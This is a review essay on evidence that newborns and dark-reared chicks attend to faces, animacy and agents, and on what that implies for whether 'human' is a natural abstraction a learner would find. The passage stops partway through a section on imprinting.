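# Infants' detection of faces, living things and agents as evidence that people are a category any learner would single out

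## What infants are said to know about people, and how it is tested

Infants pay attention to other people from the first days of life. Simion, Di Giorgio and colleagues report in *The processing of social stimuli in early infancy* (2011) that newborns turn towards face-like patterns, look at them longer than at other equally complex patterns, and pick out the way a living thing moves. By three months, infants look longer when a hand keeps reaching over a barrier that is no longer there. Developmental psychologists have measured abilities like these since the late 1950s, when Robert Fantz began recording what young infants look at. They still disagree about how much these abilities depend on learning.

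The disagreement bears on whether people form a category that any capable learner would find. If babies quickly come to treat people as special, perhaps other learners would too. But evolution may have equipped babies to find people, in which case their speed is a poor guide to what a different learner would do. Some writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) hold the first view. They argue that "human" is a natural abstraction, a summary of part of the world so useful for prediction that many different learners should arrive at it. "Tree" is a plausible example, since anyone who knows that a thing is a tree can predict roots, bark and slow growth without checking each one.

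Calling people a privileged category could mean any of three things. A learner may form the category by grouping people together and separating them from everything else. It may attend to people more than to other things, which makes them a salient category. Or it may value them, so that their welfare affects what it does. A learner can do one of these without doing all three. Most adults have the category "doorknob" but rarely pay attention to doorknobs, and drivers watch for speed cameras without caring about the cameras' welfare.

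The biggest problem in research on infants is that attending to something is not the same as valuing it. Aslin (2007), in *What's in a look?*, imagines three people wearing eye-trackers as a politician comes out to speak on election night. Her husband watches her face to share her joy, and a member of the opposing party watches it in much the same way for clues to use against her next time. Her bodyguard soon stops watching her and scans the faces and hands of the people around her. Someone who judged affection by looking time would conclude that the rival likes her as much as her husband does and that the bodyguard likes her least.

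Researchers also slide between five categories that a baby could in principle have one at a time:

- A face is an arrangement of features, in the simplest case two eyes above a mouth. Dolls have faces, and adults see them in clouds.
- An animate thing is alive and able to move itself, as a crab or a cat is.
- An agent is anything that a viewer treats as acting towards a goal, which can include a triangle on a screen.
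- A human is a member of one biological species, awake or asleep, seen from the front or from behind. To a human baby, other humans are conspecifics, members of its own species.
- A person is a particular someone with feelings, thoughts and relationships, whom others can get to know.

Findings from infant experiments are mostly about faces, living things and agents rather than humans in particular. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) says that an agent "may be a person or a hen", and that an infant can treat an animated ball with a cartoon face as a social being. Newborns attend equally to the direct gaze of a human, a monkey and a sheep, and equally to the movements of a human and a hen. A newborn's preference for a face is therefore weak evidence that the newborn has the category "human".

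### What a longer look shows

Young infants cannot answer questions, so most of the evidence comes from where they look and for how long. In a preferential looking test, the experimenter shows two displays side by side, and an observer who does not know which display is on which side records where the infant looks more. If the displays are photographs of a cat and a chair, for example, infants might spend 65% of their looking time on the cat over twenty trials, with the sides swapped halfway. They can evidently tell the photographs apart, but they may look longer at the cat because it is an animal or because its picture has a rounder outline or stronger contrast.

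An even split would have shown even less because, as Aslin points out, infants may see a difference and have no preference. The finding that newborns looked equally at the human, the monkey and the sheep is evidence against a strong preference for human faces, but it does not show whether newborns can tell the three apart.

Habituation avoids the problem by repeating a display, or a kind of display, until the infant gets bored and looks less. The experimenter then changes it. Suppose a baby sees a series of cat photographs and looks at each of the first three for about twenty seconds. When her average over three consecutive trials drops below ten seconds, she has met the usual stopping rule of a 50% fall, and she is shown a new cat and a dog. If she looks longer at the dog than at the new cat, she has picked up something that the cats share and the dog lacks.

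Aslin objects that the choice of pictures in this design can produce almost any result. If the cats are nearly identical, almost any dog will revive looking, but if they vary widely, a dog may not. Infants also sometimes look longer at the familiar display, even after they have met the stopping rule, and researchers have had no reliable way to predict when. A baby who groups cats together at the end of a habituation test may have formed the group during the test, so the same method cannot show that babies already have a category of people. A preferential looking test with no training phase does measure a preference the baby had before the test, but it cannot show whether that preference was built in or learned at home.

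Even a clear result doesn't show what kind of category the infant has. Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, distinguishes knowing what something looks like from knowing what it is. Three-month-olds can tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, but they might do so without any idea of what a dog is. Mandler thinks an early concept of an animal is about what animals do, namely start moving by themselves and respond to other things. To study such concepts, Mandler and Laraine McDonough had infants imitate simple events with small models and observed which objects they extended the actions to. Likewise, an infant who forms the category "human" might only recognise a shape, or might have some notion of what things with that shape are like.

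A third kind of study tests whether events break an infant's expectations. An infant repeatedly watches an agent jump over a wall to reach a goal until she looks for less time. The wall is then changed so that the agent no longer needs to jump. In one test event the agent takes a new, sensible path, and in the other it repeats the old jump. The old jump is more familiar, so if infants look longer at it, the novelty of the path cannot be the reason.

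Critics have long suspected that such effects are noise or reactions to visual change. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of this type, covering objects as well as agents, with 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 1.7 seconds longer at events that were only visually new than at the last familiar trial. Both effects are small (0.29 and 0.24 of a standard deviation, respectively), and different factors predicted them. The response to unexpected events was smaller in studies with older infants, whereas the response to visual novelty was larger after full habituation than after a fixed number of trials. If surprise were only a response to visual novelty, the same factors should have affected both.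 The true effect of surprise may be somewhat smaller than estimated, because one of two tests for publication bias found signs that imprecise studies with weak results were missing.

So looking can reflect an expectation about how agents behave, but it is a blunt measure. When Dunn and Bremner (2016) tested six-month-olds, total looking time did not differ between a new object and one that the experimenters had secretly switched for another, but the infants' glances at other people did. Expecting an agent to behave in a certain way is also different from liking it. Infants from about three months tend to look at a puppet that has helped another puppet up a hill, and six-month-olds tend to reach for it, which many researchers interpret as a preference for kindness. Spelke doubts this because looking and touching are ways of exploring, and the helper had ended a string of failures and made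 something new happen, so curiosity might explain both.

Looking tests can also underestimate infants. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned the brains of awake infants while they watched pictures from twelve categories, such as cats, crabs, trees and shopping carts. The analysis included 101 two-month-olds. In a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise things, the two-month-olds' responses to animate things already resembled one another more than they resembled responses to inanimate things. Infants' looking does not show this division until about ten months. After controlling for size, elongation, colour and compactness, brain activity correlated with the animate/inanimate division at 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. At every age, responses to a rubber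 duck resembled responses to animals, so the division seems to depend more on looking like an animal than on being alive. None of the pictures showed people, so the finding concerns the category "animate" and is not evidence about the category "human".

### What "innate" means

Much of the argument about where these abilities come from depends on the word "innate", which philosophers have failed to define precisely. *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out four proposed definitions, each with known shortcomings: an innate trait is one that genes encode, one that develops invariantly, one whose development resists disturbance, or a psychological disposition that the environment merely triggers. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, argues that in debates about the mind "innate" should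 simply mean "unlearned", where learning is any process that extracts information from input according to some set of rules. Similarly, a tendency to attend or respond to something is a built-in bias if it does not depend on having experienced that thing.

A preference found in newborns may still depend on experience. A baby tested at two days old has already spent hours among faces and months in the womb, where she could hear a voice and feel movement. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, cite reports of a preference for face-like patterns a few minutes after birth and even before it. If those reports are right, the babies had very little chance to learn the preference from actual faces, but activity in the developing brain could still have influenced it. Spelke describes work on fetal mice in which the retina generates waves of activity resembling the flow of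 a scene past a moving animal. These waves reach the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that directs the eyes, and may help build or sharpen the sense of depth before the mouse sees anything.

Late appearance also doesn't show that a trait is learned. Adult teeth appear years after birth without any learning, and some mental traits may mature in a similar way. Unlearned traits can also change. Carruthers gives the example that babies dislike bitter tastes without having to learn to, but many people come to enjoy them.

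A built-in bias can draw infants to people without being specifically about people. Newborns look longer at shapes with more elements in the upper half than at the same shapes upside down, even when the shapes look nothing like faces. In a nursery, such a bias would draw a baby's eyes to faces, because faces have more features in the upper half and adults often bring theirs close. In some other setting, it would draw them to something else. Every learner has something built in, since, as Carruthers remarks, nobody can learn how to learn from nothing. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a learner with no biases would make of people. A better question is what a learner would make of people if none of its biases favoured them, whether by design or by chance.

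### Three accounts

Spelke defends the core knowledge view, as does the developmental psychologist Susan Carey. On this view, infants start with a handful of systems, each devoted to one domain: places, objects, number, geometry, agents and social beings. The systems work automatically and unconsciously from birth, and humans share them with many other animals. Their contents are abstract. The agent system deals with causes, goals and efficient action, and the social system deals with beings who share experiences and form lasting bonds. In Spelke's version, the concepts of agent and social being are close to built in, but neither system begins with a description of the human body, so infants have to learn what is distinctive about people.

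Francesca Simion and Chiara Turati assume much less is built in. In *Why Faces Are Not Special to Newborns*, Turati (2004) attributes the preference for faces to the combined effect of general constraints on newborn vision, which faces happen to satisfy. These include a preference for top-heavy patterns and a preference for patterns whose outline fits their contents, with more features where the shape is wider. Experience with faces then turns a general system into a specialised one. Simion and Turati therefore disagree with John Morton and Mark Johnson, who proposed a built-in guide made for face-like patterns, Conspec, alongside a system that learns about faces, Conlern. Simion and colleagues do, however, regard the newborn's response to the movement of living things as an innate predisposition.

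The remaining account relies on learning from input. In a version that Kobylkov and Vallortigara describe, the monkey brain has a map of the visual field from birth, and the part serving the centre of gaze responds best to simple properties such as curvature. Faces have those properties and often fall at the centre of gaze, so that part comes to specialise in faces without any prior bias towards them. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that this does not explain why that part prefers those properties, and that evolution may have fixed the preference because faces mattered for survival.

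Artificial neural networks give some support to the learning account. O'Doherty and colleagues found that a network matched the two-month-olds' brain responses better after it was trained on images than before, and that training without labels gave similar results. A learner can therefore extract the features behind the infants' categories from images alone. It is still unclear whether the infants did so, since they had only two months of blurry vision to learn from, and O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that some ability to separate categories may be present from birth. An infant's input is also an unusual sample of the world, because it includes a lot of the faces, voices and hands of the few people who look after her.

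## Newborn babies shown face-like patterns

In 1975 Goren, Sarty and Wu reported that babies with a median age of nine minutes turned their eyes and heads to follow a moving drawing of a face. They turned less far for a drawing with scrambled features or a blank head shape. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, recall that psychologists largely ignored this finding for more than a decade. Other experimenters had found that one-month-olds looked equally at intact and scrambled faces, while two-month-olds looked longer at intact ones. Those results suggested that babies learn about faces gradually, which did not fit with a preference minutes after birth.

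With two colleagues, Morton and Johnson repeated the experiment on 24 babies in their first hour of life, at an average age of 37 minutes. Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap beneath a large protractor. The experimenter shuffled three white, head-shaped cards (a face, a scrambled face and a blank) and held one about 20 centimetres from the baby's eyes. She could see only the backs of the cards, which were identical. Once the baby looked at the card, she moved it sideways at about 5 degrees a second, and two judges worked out from video how far the baby had turned. On average the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank for 21. Most of the extra tracking therefore came from the card having features at all, and arranging them as a face added only 8 degrees.

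The basic result has mostly held up. Maurer and Young found in 1983 that newborns' eyes followed a face farther than a badly scrambled one, though not reliably farther than a mildly scrambled one. Easterbrook and colleagues failed to replicate the preference in 1999. But *Face Orientation and Motion Differently Affect the Deployment of Visual Attention* reports that other teams have found that newborns prefer upright faces in both still and moving displays, and in both photographs and drawings.

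To find out which part of the face matters, Morton and Johnson's group tested 41 more babies, aged 15 to 69 minutes, with four patterns: a detailed face, three black squares where the eyes and mouth would go, the same squares upside down, and intact features in the wrong places. The babies' eyes followed the detailed face farther than the upside-down squares or the misplaced features. They followed the upright squares less far than the detailed face, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064). They also did not follow the upright squares reliably farther than the upside-down ones. These tracking tests therefore do not establish that three squares arranged like a face are enough, although later measurements of looking time do show a preference for upright squares over upside-down ones.

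### A guide and a learner

Newborns preferred faces, one-month-olds apparently didn't, and two-month-olds did again. Morton and Johnson suspected that the one-month-olds' result was due to the task used to test them.

Their group first used a standard looking test, in which an infant sees one picture straight ahead and the experimenter removes it when the infant looks away. Five-week-olds looked at every picture for about 20 seconds, while ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. The group then sat infants on an adult's lap in a chair that slowly rotated through 90 degrees, so the infants had to turn their heads and eyes to keep a picture in view, much as newborns do when a card moves. In the chair, 38 five-week-olds kept the face in view longer than three scrambled or simplified versions, and ten-week-olds showed no preference. Among the youngest infants, those aged 23 to 30 days preferred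 the face to two of the three alternatives, and those aged 34 to 43 days showed no significant preference.

Morton and Johnson concluded that two separate mechanisms were at work. A single ability that fades at one month and then recovers cannot explain why four-week-olds still preferred the face in the chair test. The chair test is not simply more sensitive than the looking test either, because it missed the preference that ten-week-olds showed in the looking test.

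Conspec, the built-in guide, contains information about where the parts of a face lie relative to one another. In the simplest version, this is three high-contrast blobs, two above one, on something about the size of a face. The information only has to be good enough to pick out a parent's face from the other things a baby is likely to see, so it doesn't have to be specific to humans. Morton and Johnson suggest that even two circles side by side might do. When a matching pattern appears towards the edge of the baby's view, Conspec turns the baby's eyes to it. Newborns can't follow a moving object smoothly, so their eyes jump to it each time it has drifted about 10 degrees. Following a card is therefore a series of turns towards the edge of view, which Conspec can guide. Conspec doesn't affect how long a baby stares at a picture that is already straight ahead.

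Conlern learns what particular members of the species look like. Despite its name, it may be an ordinary learning system that becomes good at recognising faces because Conspec keeps turning the baby's eyes to them. Morton and Johnson thought that expertise with faces could come from practice because of a finding by Diamond and Carey about dog experts. Turning a face upside down makes it unusually hard to recognise, which had led some psychologists to argue that adults must have machinery made for faces. Diamond and Carey found that people who had judged a breed of dog for at least ten years had the same trouble with upside-down dogs of that breed.

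On their theory, Conspec works mainly through the superior colliculus and other structures below the cortex. In the second or third month, the cortex starts to control where the infant looks and suppresses Conspec, so the preference disappears from tracking tests. Meanwhile, the infant has learned enough about faces through Conlern to prefer them in looking tests. By five months, infants find a still drawing of a face dull. At 19 weeks, 12 of 15 infants looked at it less than at any of the scrambled versions, but five-month-olds preferred the face again when its features moved.

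The theory took its structure from work on chicks, which have one system that draws them to a hen-like head and another that learns what their own mother looks like. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014), in *The two-process theory of face processing*, compare Conspec to a tutor for Conlern because it selects the input to the developing cortex. If that is right, and Conlern is an ordinary learner, the unusual part of how a baby learns about faces is the selection of examples. A quite different learner might form a similar idea of a face from the same examples, but it would have no Conspec to select them.

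### More at the top than at the bottom

An older explanation, the "sensory hypothesis", does not require newborns to have any information about faces. On this account, they look at whatever has the most contrast in the range of detail they can see, and faces happen to have plenty of it. Any picture can be described mathematically as a sum of waves of light and dark. The amplitude of each wave is its contrast, and its phase is its position, so the phases together determine where edges and blobs fall. Newborns see almost nothing finer than two waves per degree of their field of view, and are most sensitive to between 0.2 and 0.5 waves per degree.

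Kleiner tested this in 1987 on 48 newborns averaging 1.7 days old. She combined the amplitudes of a drawn face with the phases of a lattice, and vice versa. The babies preferred patterns with the face's amplitudes, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the choice was between the face itself and the pattern with the face's amplitudes and the lattice's phases, they spent 69% of their looking time on the face. Morton and Johnson concluded that the arrangement of the features mattered too.

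Kleiner's result could also reflect a preference for top-heavy patterns, because the face had more in its upper half than its lower half and the hybrid was almost symmetrical. Simion, Macchi Cassia and colleagues had measured this preference in one- to four-day-olds. They arranged five black squares in a square frame, for instance as a T, and paired each pattern with its upside-down version.

Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002), in *Newborns' Preference for Faces*, then tried to separate the two explanations using only three black squares in a head-shaped outline. The babies were between one and four days old:

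- Sixteen babies saw two lopsided patterns, neither of which resembled a face. They looked for 54 seconds at the one with two squares at the top and 38 seconds at the one with two at the bottom.
- Fifteen babies saw a lopsided top-heavy pattern beside a proper face-like triangle. They looked at the face for 41 seconds and the other pattern for 35, which was not a significant difference.
- Fifteen babies saw a face-like triangle in the lower half of the outline and an upside-down triangle in the upper half. They looked at the upside-down triangle for 44 seconds and the face-like one for 23.

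Turati and colleagues concluded that newborns like faces because faces belong to a much broader class of top-heavy patterns. They have good evidence that top-heaviness attracts newborns, but weaker evidence that a face-like arrangement adds nothing. The test with a proper face included only fifteen babies, eleven of whom glanced more often at the face, so it could easily have missed a small preference for faces.

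The test with the low-placed triangle seems to be stronger evidence against Conspec, but a pattern with eyes below the middle of the head doesn't look much like a face. Morton and Johnson also never claimed that newborns would prefer faces to every other pattern. They had found that newborns turned far more for a checkerboard designed to suit their vision than for a face. Conspec could exist alongside stronger preferences of this kind, as Turati and colleagues accept. They also consider a template so loose that any top-heavy pattern would trigger it, but they think the T shapes make a general preference for such patterns the simpler explanation.

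Newborns may also be drawn to faces by another general property that Turati proposed, the match between a pattern's contents and its outline. Macchi Cassia, Valenza and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Congruency as a Nonspecific Perceptual Property Contributing to Newborns' Face Preference*. In patterns that did not look like faces, the property attracted newborns as strongly as a face-like arrangement did. It is less clear why babies like top-heavy patterns. One proposal is that they see better in the upper part of their field of view, perhaps because the superior colliculus plays a large part in exploring it.

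By three months the general preferences no longer explain what infants do. Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, report that infants of that age prefer a face to a scrambled face with more features at the top. They attribute the change to three months of seeing faces. Turati and colleagues suggested testing whether the preference for top-heavy patterns also disappears at about six weeks, which could help to settle what happens earlier. If it does disappear then, one mechanism probably produces both that preference and the preference for faces.

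### Dark marks on a lighter surface

A simple preference for more things at the top should not depend on whether those things are dark or light. Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, tested this with 105 babies aged 13 to 168 hours. With three black squares on a white head shape, babies looked longer at the upright pattern than at the upside-down one. With white squares on black, they showed no preference. The preference returned when the researchers put a small black square inside each white one, like a pupil in an eye. Babies then turned to the upright pattern 17.3 times on average and to the upside-down pattern 12.1 times.

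Photographs gave similar results. Fifteen of 16 newborns looked longer at a woman's face with its features upright than at the same face with its features upside down. Only 9 of 15 other newborns did so when shown photographic negatives. Babies also looked longer at a face lit from above than at the same face lit from below.

Light from above leaves the eye sockets and mouth darker than the skin around them, and the pupil and iris are darker than the white of the eye. Farroni and colleagues think natural selection may have made newborns sensitive to one or both of these patterns, so that they find faces, or faces looking at them. The head outline also matters. Earlier work found no preference for top-heavy arrangements without a surrounding border, so babies are not just responding to anything high up in their field of view.

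Simion and Di Giorgio reply that failing to find a preference in negative images proves little. Reversing light and dark shifts the phase of every wave in the picture by 180 degrees, which might make the pattern harder for a newborn to make out. People also tend to see dark areas as objects and light areas as background, which could explain why the preference returned when small black squares gave the babies dark objects to look at. The tests with negatives therefore don't rule out a preference for top-heavy patterns, provided that it applies to dark marks on a lighter surface inside an outline.

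A preference with all those conditions begins to resemble a face detector. Farroni and colleagues argue that researchers cannot settle the matter by showing babies ever stranger patterns, because nobody has an independent way to decide which of two odd patterns is more like a face. They propose judging the bias by whether it reliably turns babies towards faces in the surroundings where babies normally grow up. The bias passes that test on both accounts, and few natural objects share the pattern of shadows on a face.

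### Recordings from newborn brains

Researchers can learn little from looking tests about which parts of the brain are involved. Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of awake babies aged one to four days. The babies saw simple patterns that faded in and out once every 1.25 seconds. If a baby's brain responds to the patterns, part of its activity should rise and fall at the same rate, and researchers can pick out that rhythm even from a short recording.

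The rhythm was stronger for upright face-like patterns than for upside-down ones. *Face Processing in Newborns*, a summary of the study, locates the difference in a group of electrodes at the back of the head (p < 0.003) and another at the right front (p < 0.049). Buiatti and colleagues estimated that the activity came from several areas of the cortex, more on the right than the left, which partly overlap with those adults use for faces. They concluded that a cortical route specialised for faces already works at birth.

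This is a problem for Morton and Johnson's claim that the cortex does little in the first weeks. It is much less of a problem for the top-heavy account, because turning a face upside down also moves the extra blob from the top to the bottom. The overlap with adult face areas doesn't show which explanation is right either. Simion and Di Giorgio cite a brain-imaging study in which those areas in adults responded more to top-heavy patterns, even when the patterns did not look like faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara add that scalp recordings can locate activity only approximately.

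Later studies haven't settled how specialised the young cortex is. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, describe earlier results for that age group as mixed, especially when pictures appear in rapid succession. In their experiments, each picture appeared for a sixth of a second and every sixth picture was a face. This is much harder for a young infant than Buiatti's test, in which a pattern came and went every 1.25 seconds, so if a rapid test found no face-selective activity, that would not contradict Buiatti's result.

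### What the babies had already seen

Johnson and colleagues list Charles Nelson among those who have questioned whether infants have information about faces from birth. One reason for doubt is that even newborns have already spent time among faces. Turati and colleagues acknowledge that cause and effect could therefore be reversed in their own experiments, with babies learning to prefer top-heavy patterns because the faces they have seen are top-heavy.

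Morton and Johnson gave several reasons to doubt that the youngest babies had learned to prefer faces. The staff and experimenters in the 1975 study wore masks over part of their faces. If babies were learning the preference, it should be larger in older newborns, but among the 41 babies in the four-pattern experiment the correlation between age and preference was slightly negative (−0.20, not significant). Among 20 babies on their second day of life it was −0.50. These correlations are decent evidence against slow learning over hours but, as Morton and Johnson concede, they don't rule out very fast learning in the first few minutes after birth. The masks also left part of each face visible, and babies could have learned from that part.

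Fast learning has become somewhat more plausible since then. In *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth*, Lai, Ciacchella and colleagues (2025) tested newborns whose exposure to faces staff had tried to limit by keeping their own at a distance. They showed the babies a photograph of one woman for a minute, then mixed fifty repeats of it with fifty new faces and fifty repeats of a chessboard. In the eleven babies with usable recordings, who were about five hours old on average, brain responses to the familiar face differed from responses to new ones. The abstract and the discussion are inconsistent about whether one response was larger or smaller for the familiar face, so the details are uncertain. But if newborns can remember a particular face after seeing it for a minute, they might learn something about faces in general before anyone tests them.

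Lai and colleagues also conclude that newborns process faces differently from objects, but their evidence for this is weaker. A chessboard differs from a photograph of a woman in many ways besides not being a face. One brain response peaked later for new faces than for the familiar face or the chessboard, but that difference may have been due to repetition, because the babies saw each new face only once and saw the familiar face and the chessboard repeatedly.

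The most direct way to rule out experience of faces would be to test babies before birth. Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017) tried this in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, with 39 fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy. They shone three spots of light through the mother's abdomen, arranged from the fetus's point of view as either two above one or one above two. They moved the lights slowly away from the centre of its view for about five seconds, five times for each arrangement, and watched its head on ultrasound. After subtracting turns away from the lights, they counted an average of 0.77 head turns towards the lights with two above one and 0.08 towards those with one above two (p = 0.005). They concluded that babies do not need to see faces after birth to have the preference.

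Reid and colleagues soon corrected their study's means and standard deviations for separate turns towards and away from the lights, which were wrong because of a mistake in a table. The direction of the effects stayed the same. In another correction in 2018, they disclosed that they had excluded two fetuses with corrupted recordings. Meanwhile, Scheel and colleagues criticised the study's analysis, its interpretation of fetal behaviour and its assumptions about how light passes through the body. In *Response to Scheel et al* (2018), Reid's group defended its conclusions and said that the best test would be for another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

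The argument about light is particularly serious, because if the fetuses couldn't make out three separate spots, they weren't responding to a face-like pattern. Reid and colleagues had calculated that a beam would spread to about 12 millimetres across after passing through 30 millimetres of tissue. Two of the critics thought the spots might have merged into an egg-shaped blob, as The Daily Beast reported in *The viral fetuses recognize faces theory is wrong*. Marco Del Giudice, whose estimates of light in the womb Reid's group had used, told the outlet that both the study and the critique involved "a certain amount of guesswork".

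The fetal results also don't match the newborn results. The fetuses saw bright spots on a dark background, and Farroni's newborns showed no preference for white squares on black. Reid and colleagues point to a computer model of the fetal visual system that responds most strongly to white dots on black, but that does not explain why newborns would behave differently. They also used no top-heavy pattern that wasn't face-like, so their result would support either account of the preference. Reissland, Wood and colleagues still treat when humans become experts at processing faces as unresolved in *Testing fetal abilities*, a later feasibility study led by a member of Reid's team. The fetal study is therefore weak evidence that the preference is built in, and the tests in the first hour after birth are better evidence.

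Even if the fetal result is correct, it shows only that fetuses respond to three spots of light. Newborns respond to just three dark squares in an outline, without a nose, a body or any sign of life. Morton and Johnson say their results do not show that newborns have any idea of what a face means, only that "they will track farther a pattern that has facelike properties". This coarse trigger for attention probably doesn't depend on having seen faces and may not be specific to them. A baby with only this trigger would have no reason to group its mother's face with the back of her head, or to expect her to want anything. But it would spend a lot of time looking at people, and so have many chances to learn about them.

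## Chicks hatched in the dark

Even a baby tested in its first hour has already seen something, but a domestic chick can be hatched in a dark incubator and carried to the test in the dark, so the first things it sees are the two objects it has to choose between. Chicks see well and walk soon after hatching, so the experimenter only has to record where they go. *Face processing in animal models* (Sgadò, Pross and colleagues, 2024) reports that darkness doesn't harm a chick's developing visual system, as it does in many mammals. A chick that heads for a face under these conditions can't have learned to do so from seeing faces.

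### Stuffed hens

In 1988 Mark Johnson, who later proposed Conspec with Morton, and Gabriel Horn gave dark-reared chicks a choice between various alternatives and a stuffed hen of the junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken. *Early predispositions for social stimuli*, Rosa Salva's doctoral thesis, describes the experiments. Chicks preferred the hen to a red box, and adding black stripes to make the box more complex did not make it more attractive. They showed no preference for the intact hen over a hen reassembled with its body parts in the wrong places, or over a box with a hen's body parts mounted on its sides. They did prefer the intact hen to a box with small squares of a hen's pelt stuck on it at random.

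The chicks' attraction to a hen seemed to depend on some cluster of features that remained when the hen was in large pieces. A head and neck on a box drew them about as well as a whole hen. So did a stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat, although polecats prey on chickens.

These last results are weaker than they look, because chicks might approach a hen and a polecat equally often for different reasons. In *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019) point out that the evidence for a head preference came mostly from failures to find a difference. They tested for the preference directly by covering either the head of a stuffed animal or another part of its body. Each chick spent half an hour in a running wheel between two slowly turning stuffed animals, while a counter recorded how far the chick ran towards each.

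| Choice | Chicks that ran further towards the first | Average share of running towards the first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hen or scrambled hen | 10 of 12 | 63% |
| Whole chick or scrambled chick | 8 of 10 | 60% |
| Duck with its head showing or covered | 10 of 11 | 66% |
| Polecat with its head showing or covered | 7 of 14 | 50% |

The duck result is good evidence that a visible head attracts chicks and that the head need not be a hen's. The polecat result leaves it unclear whether this extends to mammals. Fear of a predator may have cancelled out the attraction, or 14 chicks may have been too few to reveal it. Johnson and Horn's result doesn't settle the question, because they didn't compare a polecat's head with the rest of its body.

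Chicks don't need to see a hen to develop this preference, but they do need some kind of stimulation about a day after hatching. Running in a wheel or being handled is enough. Rosa-Salva and colleagues played their chicks music in the dark. None of these experiences shows a chick what a hen looks like, so the preference is still a built-in bias, but one that depends on experience of other things. Lorenzi and Vallortigara, in *Evolutionary and Neural Bases of the Sense of Animacy*, also cite direct evidence that chicks inherit differences in the strength of the preference.

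### Three squares on a card

Stuffed animals can't show whether chicks have a face detector or just like patterns with more at the top, so Rosa Salva tested chicks with drawn patterns like those used with babies. The chicks hatched in the dark and lived alone in lit cages, but they had never seen a face, because the experimenters covered their heads or eyes before handling them in the light. On its second day, each chick spent six minutes in a short runway with an orange, head-shaped card at each end.

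In the first experiment, one card had three dark squares arranged like two eyes above a beak, and the other had three squares in a vertical line, two of them in the upper half. Both patterns were symmetrical and equally top-heavy, whereas Turati's group had compared a face with a lopsided pattern. Of 138 chicks, 83 went to the face first and 55 to the line (p = 0.017). The 34 chicks that had lived with a blank head-shaped card also spent more of the test near the face, but the 104 that had lived without one did not.

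In the second experiment, 62 chicks chose between a top-heavy pattern and a bottom-heavy one, neither of which resembled a face. Exactly half went to each. Any general preference chicks have for top-heavy patterns is too weak to show up in a test of this size.

Rosa Salva then tested the two explanations against each other by pairing a face-like triangle low on the card with an upside-down triangle higher up. The 44 chicks showed no preference overall, with 20 going to the face first and 24 to the other pattern, although those that chose the face set off sooner. However, the pair of squares was at the same height in both patterns. When a further experiment with 58 chicks put the pairs at different heights, the chicks again preferred the face. Rosa Salva and Vallortigara (2010), in *Faces are special for newly hatched chicks*, conclude that the region around the eyes is crucial. Human newborns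 given a similar choice had looked almost twice as long at the upside-down triangle as at the face-like one.

Chicks therefore provide better evidence for a face detector than babies do, though their preference for faces is modest. In the first experiment, two in five chicks went to the non-face card.

### Neurons that respond to the pattern

Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024), in *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, looked for signs of this detector in the brain. They kept six chicks in separate cages with dull walls, so the birds couldn't see their reflections, and wore black masks when feeding or handling them. When the chicks were a week old, the team implanted fine wires in the caudolateral nidopallium, a forebrain area that combines information from several senses and helps sort objects into categories. Over the next few days, they recorded from 540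 neurons while showing the chicks dark spots on a blank head shape for half a second at a time.

A neuron counted as face-selective if it responded differently to three spots arranged as two eyes above a beak than to each of six alternatives, including the same spots upside down, three spots in a line, and single features such as the beak. Forty-three neurons, or 8% of the total, met this criterion. When the team shuffled the trial labels, 3.7% met it by chance. That would be about 20 neurons, so nearly half of the 43 may be false positives. In 32 of the 43, the firing rate for the face differed from the average for the other patterns by a factor of at least two.

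Most of these neurons responded more weakly to upside-down faces, but this was bound to happen given how the team had selected them. The 39 neurons that the normal face excited also responded less to asymmetric faces, with the eyes shifted to one side, which the team had not used in the selection. Even this comparison favours the normal face somewhat, because the team had picked the neurons for their strong response to it in the same trials.

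A better check used every neuron, not just the face-selective ones. A computer program trained on their combined activity identified the normal face 24% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing among the eleven patterns. Without the face-selective neurons, a program could not distinguish upright from upside-down faces. A program trained to separate faces from everything else classed about a quarter of the asymmetric faces as faces, compared with 8% of the other non-faces.

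These neurons are unlikely to be the detector itself. About a third of them showed their longest selective response only after the pattern had disappeared, and Kobylkov and colleagues think some may be involved in attention or decisions. The detector could be in the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus, through which the area receives much of its visual input, but nobody has recorded from single neurons there in a newborn animal that has never seen a face. Another candidate is the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion and social behaviour. Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019), in *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, found that part of it became more active when chicks with no visual experience saw a stuffed hen.

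### How a chick comes to follow a box

A chick's weak preference for heads matters because it can influence what the chick imprints on. In imprinting, a young bird follows a conspicuous object, learns what it looks like through exposure alone, and then prefers it to unfamiliar objects. The review *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019) describes two processes behind this, a built-in preference that biases what the chick approaches and learning that then attaches the chick to that particular object.

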